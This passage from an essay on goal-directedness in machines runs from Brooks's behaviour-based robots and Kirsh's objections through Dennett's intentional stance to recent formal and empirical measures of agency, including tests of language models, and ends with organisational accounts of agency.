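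When the robot picked up a can, a module with a laser scanner first found a shape like a soda can and drove the robot until its arm was in line with it. The arm's own modules monitored the wheels and began moving the arm when the wheels stopped, without any signal from the first module that a can was there. Sensors on the hand then found the can, and the arm lowered the hand until the can was between its fingers. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm drew back.

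Since the hand closed whenever something broke the beam, a person could hand Herbert a can, and the arm would draw back in the same way. Herbert navigated using rules such as "when passing southbound through a door, turn left", with one set for the way out and another for the way back. The gap between its fingers, which depended on whether it was holding a can, determined which set it used, so the robot didn't need to remember that it had found one.

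Brooks reports some tens of successful trials at finding cans, over a hundred at picking them up, and many hours of reliable navigation. Herbert did the whole task in one final demonstration. Its chips worked loose about every fifteen minutes, which limited longer runs. So there is good evidence that the separate skills worked, but much weaker evidence that Herbert could reliably collect cans.

Herbert neither planned paths nor built maps, but people who watched it tended to think it did both. Brooks concluded that "intelligence is in the eye of the observer", and he took the same view of coherence and purpose. Many simple behaviours compete, and an observer sees a single creature pursuing a goal.

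This treats two claims as one. It seems true that no part of Herbert contained the goal of collecting cans, but the claim that the goal existed only in the minds of the people watching goes further. In the crowd simulation, no one had a ring around the guru as a reference value, but a ring still formed. Likewise, if someone moved a can from one desk to another, Herbert could find it there and bring it back by a different route. That is plasticity in Nagel's sense, and Herbert would have it even if no one were watching.

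An observer's summary can also be wrong. Someone who thinks Herbert is after soda cans would expect it to refuse a small jar, but a jar would break the beam just as well. It is more accurate to say that Herbert carries home whatever ends up between its fingers. If some summaries predict better than others, they aren't merely projections, and Dennett makes this predictive success the test of having a goal.

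### Allen's heading and Toto's map

Some of Brooks's other robots fit his conclusion less well. Allen had a third layer, which used sonar to pick out a distant place and set a heading toward it. The obstacle layer kept pushing the robot off this heading, so the third layer measured how far the wheels had carried it and sent down corrections. In Powers's terms, this is a control loop whose reference value is inside the robot.

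Braitenberg's cart has nothing to steer by once the lamp is switched off. Allen, by contrast, has a stored heading, which makes it turn back after a passer-by causes it to swerve. The sonar readings at that moment don't specify the direction. An observer who says that Allen is trying to reach the far end of the room is describing something an engineer could find in its third layer.

Toto, which Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, went further by making a map. It wandered through offices, using twelve sonars and a compass to recognise landmarks such as walls, corridors and clutter. When it reached a new landmark, an unused group of finite state machines assigned itself to that place and linked to the groups for neighbouring places. These groups were the nodes of the map, and the node for the robot's current position became the most active.

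To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that excited the node for the chosen place. The excitation spread from each node to its neighbours, adding up the length of the path. Suppose one route from Toto to a storeroom ran through a corridor, with stretches of 4 and 6 metres, and another ran through a laboratory, with stretches of 3 and 12. The excitation would reach Toto's current node with a total of 10 metres by the first route and 15 by the second, so Toto would set off for the corridor. The node there would then give it its next direction. No part of the robot stored the whole route. If two places were excited at once, Toto headed for the nearer one.

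The excited node meets the definition of a representation. It stands for a storeroom that Toto can't currently sense. It can be wrong, since Toto might have mistaken one stretch of wall for another. And it steers the robot to the storeroom because it stands for the storeroom. The map also compares two routes there, which is part of what a planning subject is supposed to do, but it does all this through messages between neighbouring nodes. So a system can represent a goal without a central planner, and arguments against such a planner don't by themselves count against represented goals.

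Toto also differed from a planning subject in that somebody else chose its destination and it could not consider whether the trip was worth making.

Brooks complained in 1991 that critics had misread him as rejecting every representation of the world. He wrote that he rejected traditional artificial intelligence's representation schemes and "explicit representations of goals within the machine", but allowed partial models of the world. A page later he cited Toto as proof that robots of his kind can have goals, plans and expectations. The two statements are consistent only if an "explicit" representation is something like a symbol that a central program can read, move around and combine with others, which Toto's excited node is not. Denying that a robot contains such symbols for its goals is a much weaker claim than saying that its goals exist only in an observer's description.

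Müller (2007) argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that Brooks's real innovation was to reject central control, and that his robots have as much or as little representation as traditional ones. The second claim fits Toto very well but Herbert less well, unless the gap between Herbert's fingers counts as a representation of a can.

### What concepts add

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made the most detailed case against Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He takes Brooks's challenge to be that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. He prefers to argue about concepts rather than representations because the wires in Brooks's robots already carry signals that vary with things in the world. For Kirsh, someone who has a concept grasps what different things have in common and can combine the concept with other ideas. Someone with the concept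 *red* understands that apples and paint can both be red, including apples and paint she has never seen.

Kirsh concedes that a player can do a jigsaw puzzle almost entirely by looking, even though it seems to require thought. The shape of the gap determines which piece fits, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. He expects many everyday activities to be like this. When someone makes tea for guests, perception can guide the pouring and stirring, but they still have to work out how many cups to bring and how to fit everything on the tray.

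Kirsh's objection about perception is that a creature retracing its steps after a wrong turning must recognise from behind what it previously saw from the front, so a stored snapshot of its own view won't help. He wrote this in 1987, before Matarić published her work on Toto, which weakens the objection. Toto could get lost and then find its place on the map again using a compass and expectations about which landmark should come next, without having a concept of a corridor in Kirsh's sense. But recognising a long wall is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar object from the other side.

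Kirsh imagines a robot that grasps Coke cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circular surface. The robot can't transfer this skill to a coffee cup, which has neither. A can and a cup are similar only more abstractly, as things of a size and shape that a hand can hold. A robot that relies on small, task-specific cues therefore needs new layers for each kind of object, or a designer who notices the similarity for it.

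The objection about control applies most directly to goals. Kirsh describes a creature that opens the refrigerator and chooses based on what it finds there. Each of its wants builds up like charge in a capacitor, and it acts on the strongest. This works for hunger and thirst, but not for a man who turns down a dismal breakfast because he would rather have a voucher for a five-course lunch. The lunch isn't in front of him, and he is weighing taste, comfort and diet as well as hunger. Kirsh argues that a creature with many desires must be able to represent them separately to weigh them against each other.

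This seems the hardest of his objections to answer. A designer could add a layer that inhibits eating whenever a lunch voucher is in view, but she would need another layer for a dinner invitation, and another for a promise to eat with a friend. The designer would be doing the weighing herself and building in the results. The woman who intends to catch the 8.15 train raises the same problem, because what she does tonight depends on a train she can't yet see.

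Luc Steels, who was part of the movement, reaches a similar conclusion in *Intelligence with Representation*. He and the ethologist David McFarland built small robots in Brussels that had to recharge at a station marked by a lamp. Boxes with lamps in them drained the station's supply, and a robot could dim a box's lamp by pushing against the box. None of the robots had a module for pushing boxes. One behaviour drew the robot toward the box's infrared light, and another made it back off after a collision. The two alternated until the light dimmed and the robot wandered away.

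When two such robots shared a station and adjusted how hard they worked, one sometimes did twice as much work as the other. If one robot happened to work slightly less, the other found less energy and worked more. This left more energy for the first robot, so it worked even less. Brooks's account seems exactly right here, since an observer might well call the first robot a freeloader even though nothing in it was keeping track of the other robot's work.

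Steels nonetheless thinks the approach made no real progress on language or on memory for particular events, which doesn't surprise him because its leading advocates had argued against representations. He doesn't want designers to put them in by hand. He suggests that representations begin outside the head, in pictures, pretend play and speech, and that thinking develops when people internalise them. On this account, intelligence starts the way Brooks described but can't get as far without symbols as he thought.

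### Brooks's replies

Brooks answered objections of this kind partly by arguing that they were unfair. Nobody faults a medical expert system because it can't climb a mountain, he said, and nobody should say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a fair defence of a research programme at an early stage, but a weaker defence of his larger claim that his approach could be extended to cover all of human intelligence.

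Brooks's main positive argument is about evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while humans have had writing for only some 5,000 years. Moving and sensing took most of that time to evolve, so Brooks concludes that they must be the hard part and that reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place. He considers the alternative that symbols were the key invention and sped up everything afterwards, but rejects it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. Kirsh favours something close to this alternative, since people who can talk can pass on what they have learned without genetic change. The dates fit both accounts, and they are a poor measure of difficulty because a step in evolution may take a long time for reasons that have little to do with how hard it would be to engineer.

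In 1990 Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate among the problems still to solve, and in 1991 he wrote that nobody could yet say whether his approach would extend to arbitrarily complex systems. Some results were encouraging. An early six-legged robot learned to walk in a minute or two, after about twenty trials per leg, as each leg's behaviours learned when to switch on. A later one had 23 motors and over 150 sensors. His robots had learned maps, calibration and ways for behaviours to interact, but none had learned an entirely new behaviour, and an attempt to produce one by simulated evolution had failed.

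The number of behaviours did grow. Steels reports that Sony's robot dog AIBO had about a thousand, each closely tied to its sensors. But AIBO's behaviour also depended on many internal variables, which tracked its physical state and the moods of the people around it. The Brussels robots had a simpler version, a variable that rose as the battery ran down and made them respond more strongly to the charging station's lamp. Such variables resemble Kirsh's capacitors and let a designer coordinate far more behaviours than fixed priorities could, but they still don't allow a robot to give up a meal now for the sake of a later one.

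Brooks himself listed "coherence" as an open problem. He meant that a robot should appear to an observer to have consistent goals and shouldn't flip between incompatible behaviours. But coherence also affects what the robot can do, whether or not anyone is watching. A robot that keeps switching between two doors fails to get through either, which gives an engineer a problem to fix.

### Planners above reflexes

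Many roboticists responded by combining the two approaches. *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, a set of lecture slides, describes hybrid designs in which one subsystem reasons with a symbolic model of the world and another simply reacts. A common version has three layers. The bottom layer connects sensors to motors, the middle one runs routine sequences of actions, and the top one searches for plans. The search may take longer than the robot can wait.

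Brooks thought that these hybrids suffered from the "horizon effect". The term comes from chess programs, which may only delay a loss until it lies beyond the moves they can examine. He argued that good reflexes similarly improve a hybrid robot's performance slightly, but the reasoning system's weaknesses remain and will show up later. His criticism was reasonable for the planners of 1991, which depended on models that people had largely written by hand.

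Engineers have since replaced many of those planners with trained neural networks but kept the division between slow and fast parts. In February 2025 the company Figure described Helix, a controller for its humanoid robots. Its slower part is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which interprets the scene and a person's request seven to nine times a second. Its faster part is a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images and the slower part's output into movements 200 times a second. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, which followed that September, also pairs two models. One breaks a task into steps and sends each step as an instruction in ordinary language to the other, which moves the robot.

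The fast part of such a robot owes something to Brooks, since it reacts to what the cameras show now and doesn't wait for a new plan when an object slips. But Herbert's hand closed on anything that broke the beam, whereas the fast network also receives information about what the robot is supposed to be doing. This difference matters for the dispute. The slower part sets a target for the faster one, much as the driver's lane-keeping loop sets the angle of the steering wheel.

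These designs support Kirsh's view that a robot can usefully contain a representation of its goal. An instruction in words is the kind of representation he thought a household robot would need, because its parts can be recombined. A robot that can follow "put the cup in the sink" and "put the can in the bin" can also represent putting the can in the sink, even if nobody has asked for it before. In the Google design, an engineer can read the current instruction instead of inferring it from the robot's movements.

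The designs give less support to the idea that a goal requires a central planner. Engineers used language models because good ones were available, which doesn't show that nothing else would work, and Toto represented its destination without a central planner. The slower model is also a network of many simple units, and calling it a planner describes what it does, not how it works. Whether trained networks contain plans is a separate question, which researchers have begun to study by examining the networks' internals.

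## Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

Brooks thought that a robot's purposes were something observers read into its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) agreed that we find goals by interpreting behaviour, but he didn't think this made them less real. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if the clock is full of liquid helium, and then we have to return to the physical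 stance.

In the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given what it could have learned. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants. We can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so, even if we have never seen its program. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. He allows for false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each needs a special explanation. A false belief might come from a trusted friend who was mistaken.

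Dennett's central claim is that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. On this view, if the same goal predicts a robot with a central planner and a robot made of feedback loops equally well, both robots have that goal.

On this view, whether something has a goal depends partly on the facts, because a strategy for predicting behaviour can fail. Astrology is a strategy for predicting people, but nobody is an "astrological system", because astrology doesn't predict what people do. Treating things as if they had goals works so widely that it may seem to make goals too easy to attribute. Dennett says that it works on clams and thermostats, and he describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning about how lightning "wants" to reach the ground. It is hard to say how much predictive success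 is enough.

### Real patterns

Dennett's early statements sounded less realist. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes one in which Dennett settles the question "pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". A critic could conclude that we talk about goals only because we aren't intelligent enough to predict behaviour from physics.

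Dennett replied with a thought experiment, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. Martian physicists of superb ability watch a stock exchange. They see only particles, yet they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. Dennett says they would still be missing something. They could forecast every key a broker presses, for example, without seeing that she would have placed the same order by telephone if her computer had failed.

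*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) tries to make precise what they would miss. Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. It also added random noise, in amounts that differed for most of the frames. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions can take fewer. If noise flips 1 per cent of the dots, an ideal code needs about 73 bits for the list. At 25 per cent it needs about 730. At 50 per cent it needs all 900, so the rule saves nothing, and nobody can see any bars.

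Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the data listed in full, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Goals are patterns of this kind. For example, "she intends to catch the 8.15 train" briefly describes many of a woman's movements on many mornings, except when she oversleeps.

Dennett called this position mild realism. He placed it between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are formulae written in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Unlike Brooks's remark, mild realism explains why some summaries of what Herbert does are better than others. The better ones have fewer exceptions.

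### Agents and devices

Newton's laws describe a falling stone more briefly than a list of its positions does, so the stone's path is a real pattern, but it isn't a goal. An explanation that ascribes a goal should therefore do better than rival explanations, as well as being shorter than a full list of the behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. The paper describes a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. It starts with even odds between the two and uses Bayes' rule to shift them toward whichever kind of description made the observed behaviour more probable.

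They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. Under the agent explanation, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds also favoured the agent explanation, by about 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because something without a goal would have been unlikely to get there at all.

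The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. One triangle headed for a balloon, then turned round and went to another. The comparison strongly favoured the agent explanation if agents could change goals, but would have favoured the device explanation if they couldn't. Another triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. But the comparison included only the four balloons as possible goals, so this doesn't rule out a goal of staying near walls.

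Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are relative to an observer and that something can be an agent without planning. The policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, can play well without searching ahead. A full description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

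### If actions had different effects

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as something designed for the purpose, but it isn't trying to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that a method that looks only at what a system does can mistake the rock for an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

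Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so going right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters could move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse then starts going left, the location of the cheese was part of the reason for its choice. They could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that wants to end up on the right should then set off to the left.

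A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. It runs a weaker heater for longer, but it does so by following the same rule. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy usually can't adapt. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is close to Jonas's complaint that a torpedo has only the navy's purposes, although Jonas would not have accepted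 their reasoning.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or right, which are equally likely, and chooses a direction. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

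The supposition doesn't say how good the mouse is at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider a prediction for every level of success, each as random as that level allows. They pick the one that fits the mouse best and measure how much better it does than a coin toss. If it gives probability *q* to the choice that the mouse actually makes, the score is the average of:

log₂(*q* / 0.5)

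Take a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also says 80 per cent. When the mouse goes to the cheese, this prediction gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, over a coin toss. When the mouse goes the other way, it loses about 1.32 bits. The average is:

0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits

(The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A prediction of 90 per cent would score only 0.21, because the mouse's failures would count more heavily against it.

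| What the mouse does | Score for cheese, in bits |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 |

The score measures how much knowing about the cheese helps predict the mouse's behaviour. A mouse that always goes right scores zero because it is perfectly predictable without that knowledge. One that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, the same as one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would distinguish seeking from avoiding.

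The calculation is closely related to Dennett's example of the dots. In a frame where noise flips 20 per cent of the dots, the rule about the bars saves 0.28 bits per dot, not counting the bits needed to state the rule.

A thermostat that always switches on below 20 degrees and off above it faces the same kind of choice as the mouse, so it scores the full 1 bit. Kenton and colleagues would say that it isn't an agent, and Orseau and colleagues would call it a borderline case. They disagree because they use different tests. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with chance, which is easy to beat. Orseau and colleagues compare it with the best explanation that doesn't mention a goal, and Kenton and colleagues change the world and look for a response. Dennett's idea that goals help predict behaviour doesn't settle which test is right. Chance seems the wrong comparison for deciding whether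 a thermostat has a goal, since nobody thought that thermostats behave at random.

The score also depends on which outcomes we measure. If we count a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes.

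### Cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve goals the agent can't achieve. If the grid contains no cheese, no strategy is better than any other, so a mouse that searches for cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes every agent equally directed toward anything it can't affect.

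As they acknowledge in a footnote, though, the score in the first case is zero for every mouse. It is also zero in the second, if falling in is equally good from either side. So in these cases the measure misses goals rather than detecting ones that don't exist. This is still a fault, and the same one as in Perry's missing pin, since a hungry mouse may search hard for cheese that isn't there. An observer could fix it by watching the same mouse in grids that do contain cheese, but then the score would depend on what the mouse would do elsewhere as well as what it does here.

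The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not accept cheese that it could eat only later. Experimenters can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but the list of possible goals is endless.

MacDermott and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They trained agents to reach a goal area of one to four squares on a small grid. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. But when a program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so they behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

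This probably wouldn't trouble Dennett. In *True Believers* a customer asks for baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer has no answer, because his desire was never that specific. Dennett thinks that language often forces us to state our desires more exactly than we had them. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese or food. This is a good reply for goals that no experiment could separate, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to choose between two goals that have led to the same behaviour so far and might lead to different behaviour tomorrow.

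In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice share a grid, and each can see what the other does. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to decide whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A may be making the same kind of guess about B. MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it. Game theory has methods for several agents, but they require assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. These limits on what researchers can calculate don't show that the mice lack goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

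They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. This is partly right, because the score has no value until somebody chooses the variables. But speed has no value either until somebody chooses a frame of reference, and we don't conclude that speed is a matter of opinion. Once we have chosen left, right and cheese as the variables, the mouse's score of 0.28 is a fact about the mouse.

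### Able but unwilling

The score doesn't explain why a mouse misses the cheese one time in five. It may have a poor nose, or it may not care much about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (best result the system is capable of − random result)

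Suppose a separate test shows that the mouse's nose is right only 80 per cent of the time. The mouse then scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), which is 1, because it does as well as its nose allows. If its nose is always right, the mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), which is 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, so repeating them helped. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of a block, and used the errors to calculate how tall its towers should have been. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and distracting passages from Wikipedia.

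Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each one. These models are now out of date, so the method matters more than the ranking.

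A low score doesn't necessarily mean a weak goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity as well as a tall tower, as Everitt and colleagues mention. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a system with two competing goals can look like one that pursues one goal weakly.

These measures concern goals, but intentions require more. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, because courts and philosophers have long used such signs to infer intent. A mouse that makes only one choice can't show commitment over time, even if it scores high on having cheese as a goal.

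### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect knowledge of how a system behaves in one setting may not be enough to predict its behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for systems that act on an internal model of the world. They assume the system always takes the action that is best according to its model, and that the model is right about the effects of the system's actions in the original setting.

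Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, whose effects depend on blood pressure. It has learned, correctly, that treatment A works for two patients in five and treatment B for three in five, so it prescribes B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take another drug, one that holds everybody's blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different models of the disease fit everything that the AI has seen and done:

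| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | B |
| Patients on the other drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| Patients on the other drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

Nobody can tell from the AI's record which model it has. Its goal is the same in both cases, so knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the prescription. If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, its past behaviour can't rule out any choice. Observing it in more settings narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour can't establish whether an AI intends to be fair, if fairness means that a patient would have fared just as well had they belonged to another group.

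This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer goals from a few tests, but a less serious one for Dennett. He required a system to be predictable reliably and voluminously, which includes how it would behave in settings where it hasn't been tested. The two medical AIs would behave differently in some of those settings. The problem does suggest that researchers should examine a system's internal workings when they can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this by judging an agent's actions against its internal representation of its surroundings. An agent that walks into a wall may be pursuing its goal sensibly, given a mistaken representation of where the wall is.

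### The same behaviour without a goal

Critics of Dennett object that two systems could behave alike even if only one of them has a goal. But some systems that seem alike behave differently when part of them is disabled. The heater and cooler that work against each other can pass for a single machine while both are running, but not after one is unplugged.

The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It talks as sensibly as a person, but many people feel that nothing in it wants or believes anything. Dennett disagrees. For him, "what it is to be a true believer is to be an intentional system", so if the machine is as predictable as a person from the intentional stance, it has beliefs and wants as a person does. Someone who doesn't already accept his account will think this assumes what he needs to prove.

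A better reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even if visitors could choose between only two remarks at each turn, a table for a 100-turn conversation would need more than 10³⁰ entries. Any real machine that talks sensibly for that long must produce its replies with less storage, and it may do so partly by using a state that tracks what it is trying to achieve. The table's replies must also have come from somewhere. If people wrote them, then by the reasoning of Kenton and colleagues the agent is the table together with those people.

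But if this reply is right, a system's internal workings are still relevant, at least as evidence. Dennett distinguishes how a predictive strategy works from why it works. If a woman intends to catch the 8.15 train, we can predict that she will set her alarm. Most people think her intention also explains why she sets it, and Davidson would say that her reasons cause her to do so. But if her intention is just a pattern in her behaviour that includes setting the alarm, it can't cause her to set it. Something in her has to produce the pattern, and it could be a stack of control loops or a subject that plans.

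## Goals as products of self-maintaining organisation

Jonas objected that a torpedo's miss matters only to the navy, and his objection applies to simple feedback loops in general. A thermostat wired backwards is a problem only for the householder. For a goal to belong to the system itself, there should be some standard of failure that doesn't depend on an owner or an observer.

Philosophers and biologists who take the organisational approach find this standard in the way living things keep themselves going. Their view overlaps with enactivism, which treats the mind as something an organism does with its body and surroundings. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give the heart as an example. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, liver and other organs, which keep the heart alive in return. If it stops, they fail, and so does the heart. So, whether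 or not anyone wants it to, the heart ought to pump, and at a certain rate, in the sense that the whole body depends on it.

An older theory reaches a similar result from evolutionary history. It holds that hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The organisational approach relies only on what keeps the system in existence now.

### Three conditions for agency

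Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned this idea into a definition with three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings. We can treat a desk, a lamp and a pen as one "workplace", but only because it suits us. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer, also an individual, would need another observer, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore define themselves, as a living cell does by building its own membrane.

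Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does. This is hard to pin down. A gliding bird is acting, even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Someone who dives off a cliff is acting and someone who falls off it isn't, although their bodies move in much the same way for most of the drop. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* all the conditions that govern how they interact. Then:

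dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where *p* is part of *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since each state affects the other. The asymmetry comes from *p*, the conditions that the agent can change for a time. For example, the ground holds a diver up until she changes *p* by pushing off with her legs, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether something counts as a condition or as an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice, so the equations don't yet provide a test for this asymmetry.

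Normativity means that the agent regulates its activity by norms of its own. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's body, but it doesn't serve any norm of theirs, so it isn't an action. The paper applies the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
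| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full definition describes an agent as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if left alone. The network also regulates its interactions with its environment in ways that help to maintain some of these processes. A heating system doesn't qualify, even if a faulty thermostat could destroy it by letting the house freeze and the boiler's pipes burst, because a copper pipe lasts well by itself.

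Living things meet the definition, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow that other things might too. The definition excludes systems that only satisfy norms set from outside, such as a program that maximises a score its designer chose.

Barandiaran and colleagues also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole, not from a part that acts as a central controller. This counts against a planning subject that acts as such a controller, but it doesn't favour a collection of separate reflexes. They list as an open question how to treat a reflex that helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it. The sea urchin's pincers, as Uexküll described them, are a set of such reflexes.

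### From metabolism to habits

A man who lights a cigarette after breakfast is pursuing a goal, but smoking hardly helps maintain his metabolism. Enactivists reply that habits maintain themselves too. According to *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, a habit "calls" for its own exercise, and the exercise makes it last longer. Similarly, people walking across a field wear a path in the grass, and the path attracts more walkers.

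Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated robots whose controller works like the grass. It stores points called nodes, each of which records the state of the robot's sensors and motors at some moment and how that state was changing. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes make the motors change as they did before. They also pull the robot toward states it has been in already. Each node has a weight, *w*, which determines how much influence it has and changes at the rate:

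dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here *d* is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and falls quickly toward 0 as it moves away. The weight therefore rises by up to 9 per unit of time while the robot is there and drops by about 1 while it is elsewhere. To keep a node's weight steady, the robot must spend at least a tenth of its time near that state. A new node that the robot doesn't revisit loses about 85 per cent of its influence in 1,000 units of time.

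One robot could move only along a line that had a lamp at one point. The researchers drove it back and forth on one side of the lamp for 20 units of time. They then let the nodes control it, and it kept moving back and forth at about the same pace and distance. When they returned it to its starting position, it soon resumed the pattern. They trained other robots, with two wheels and two light sensors, to approach or avoid the lamp. These habits lasted longer than unused nodes would have, because the robots' behaviour kept strengthening the nodes that produced it.

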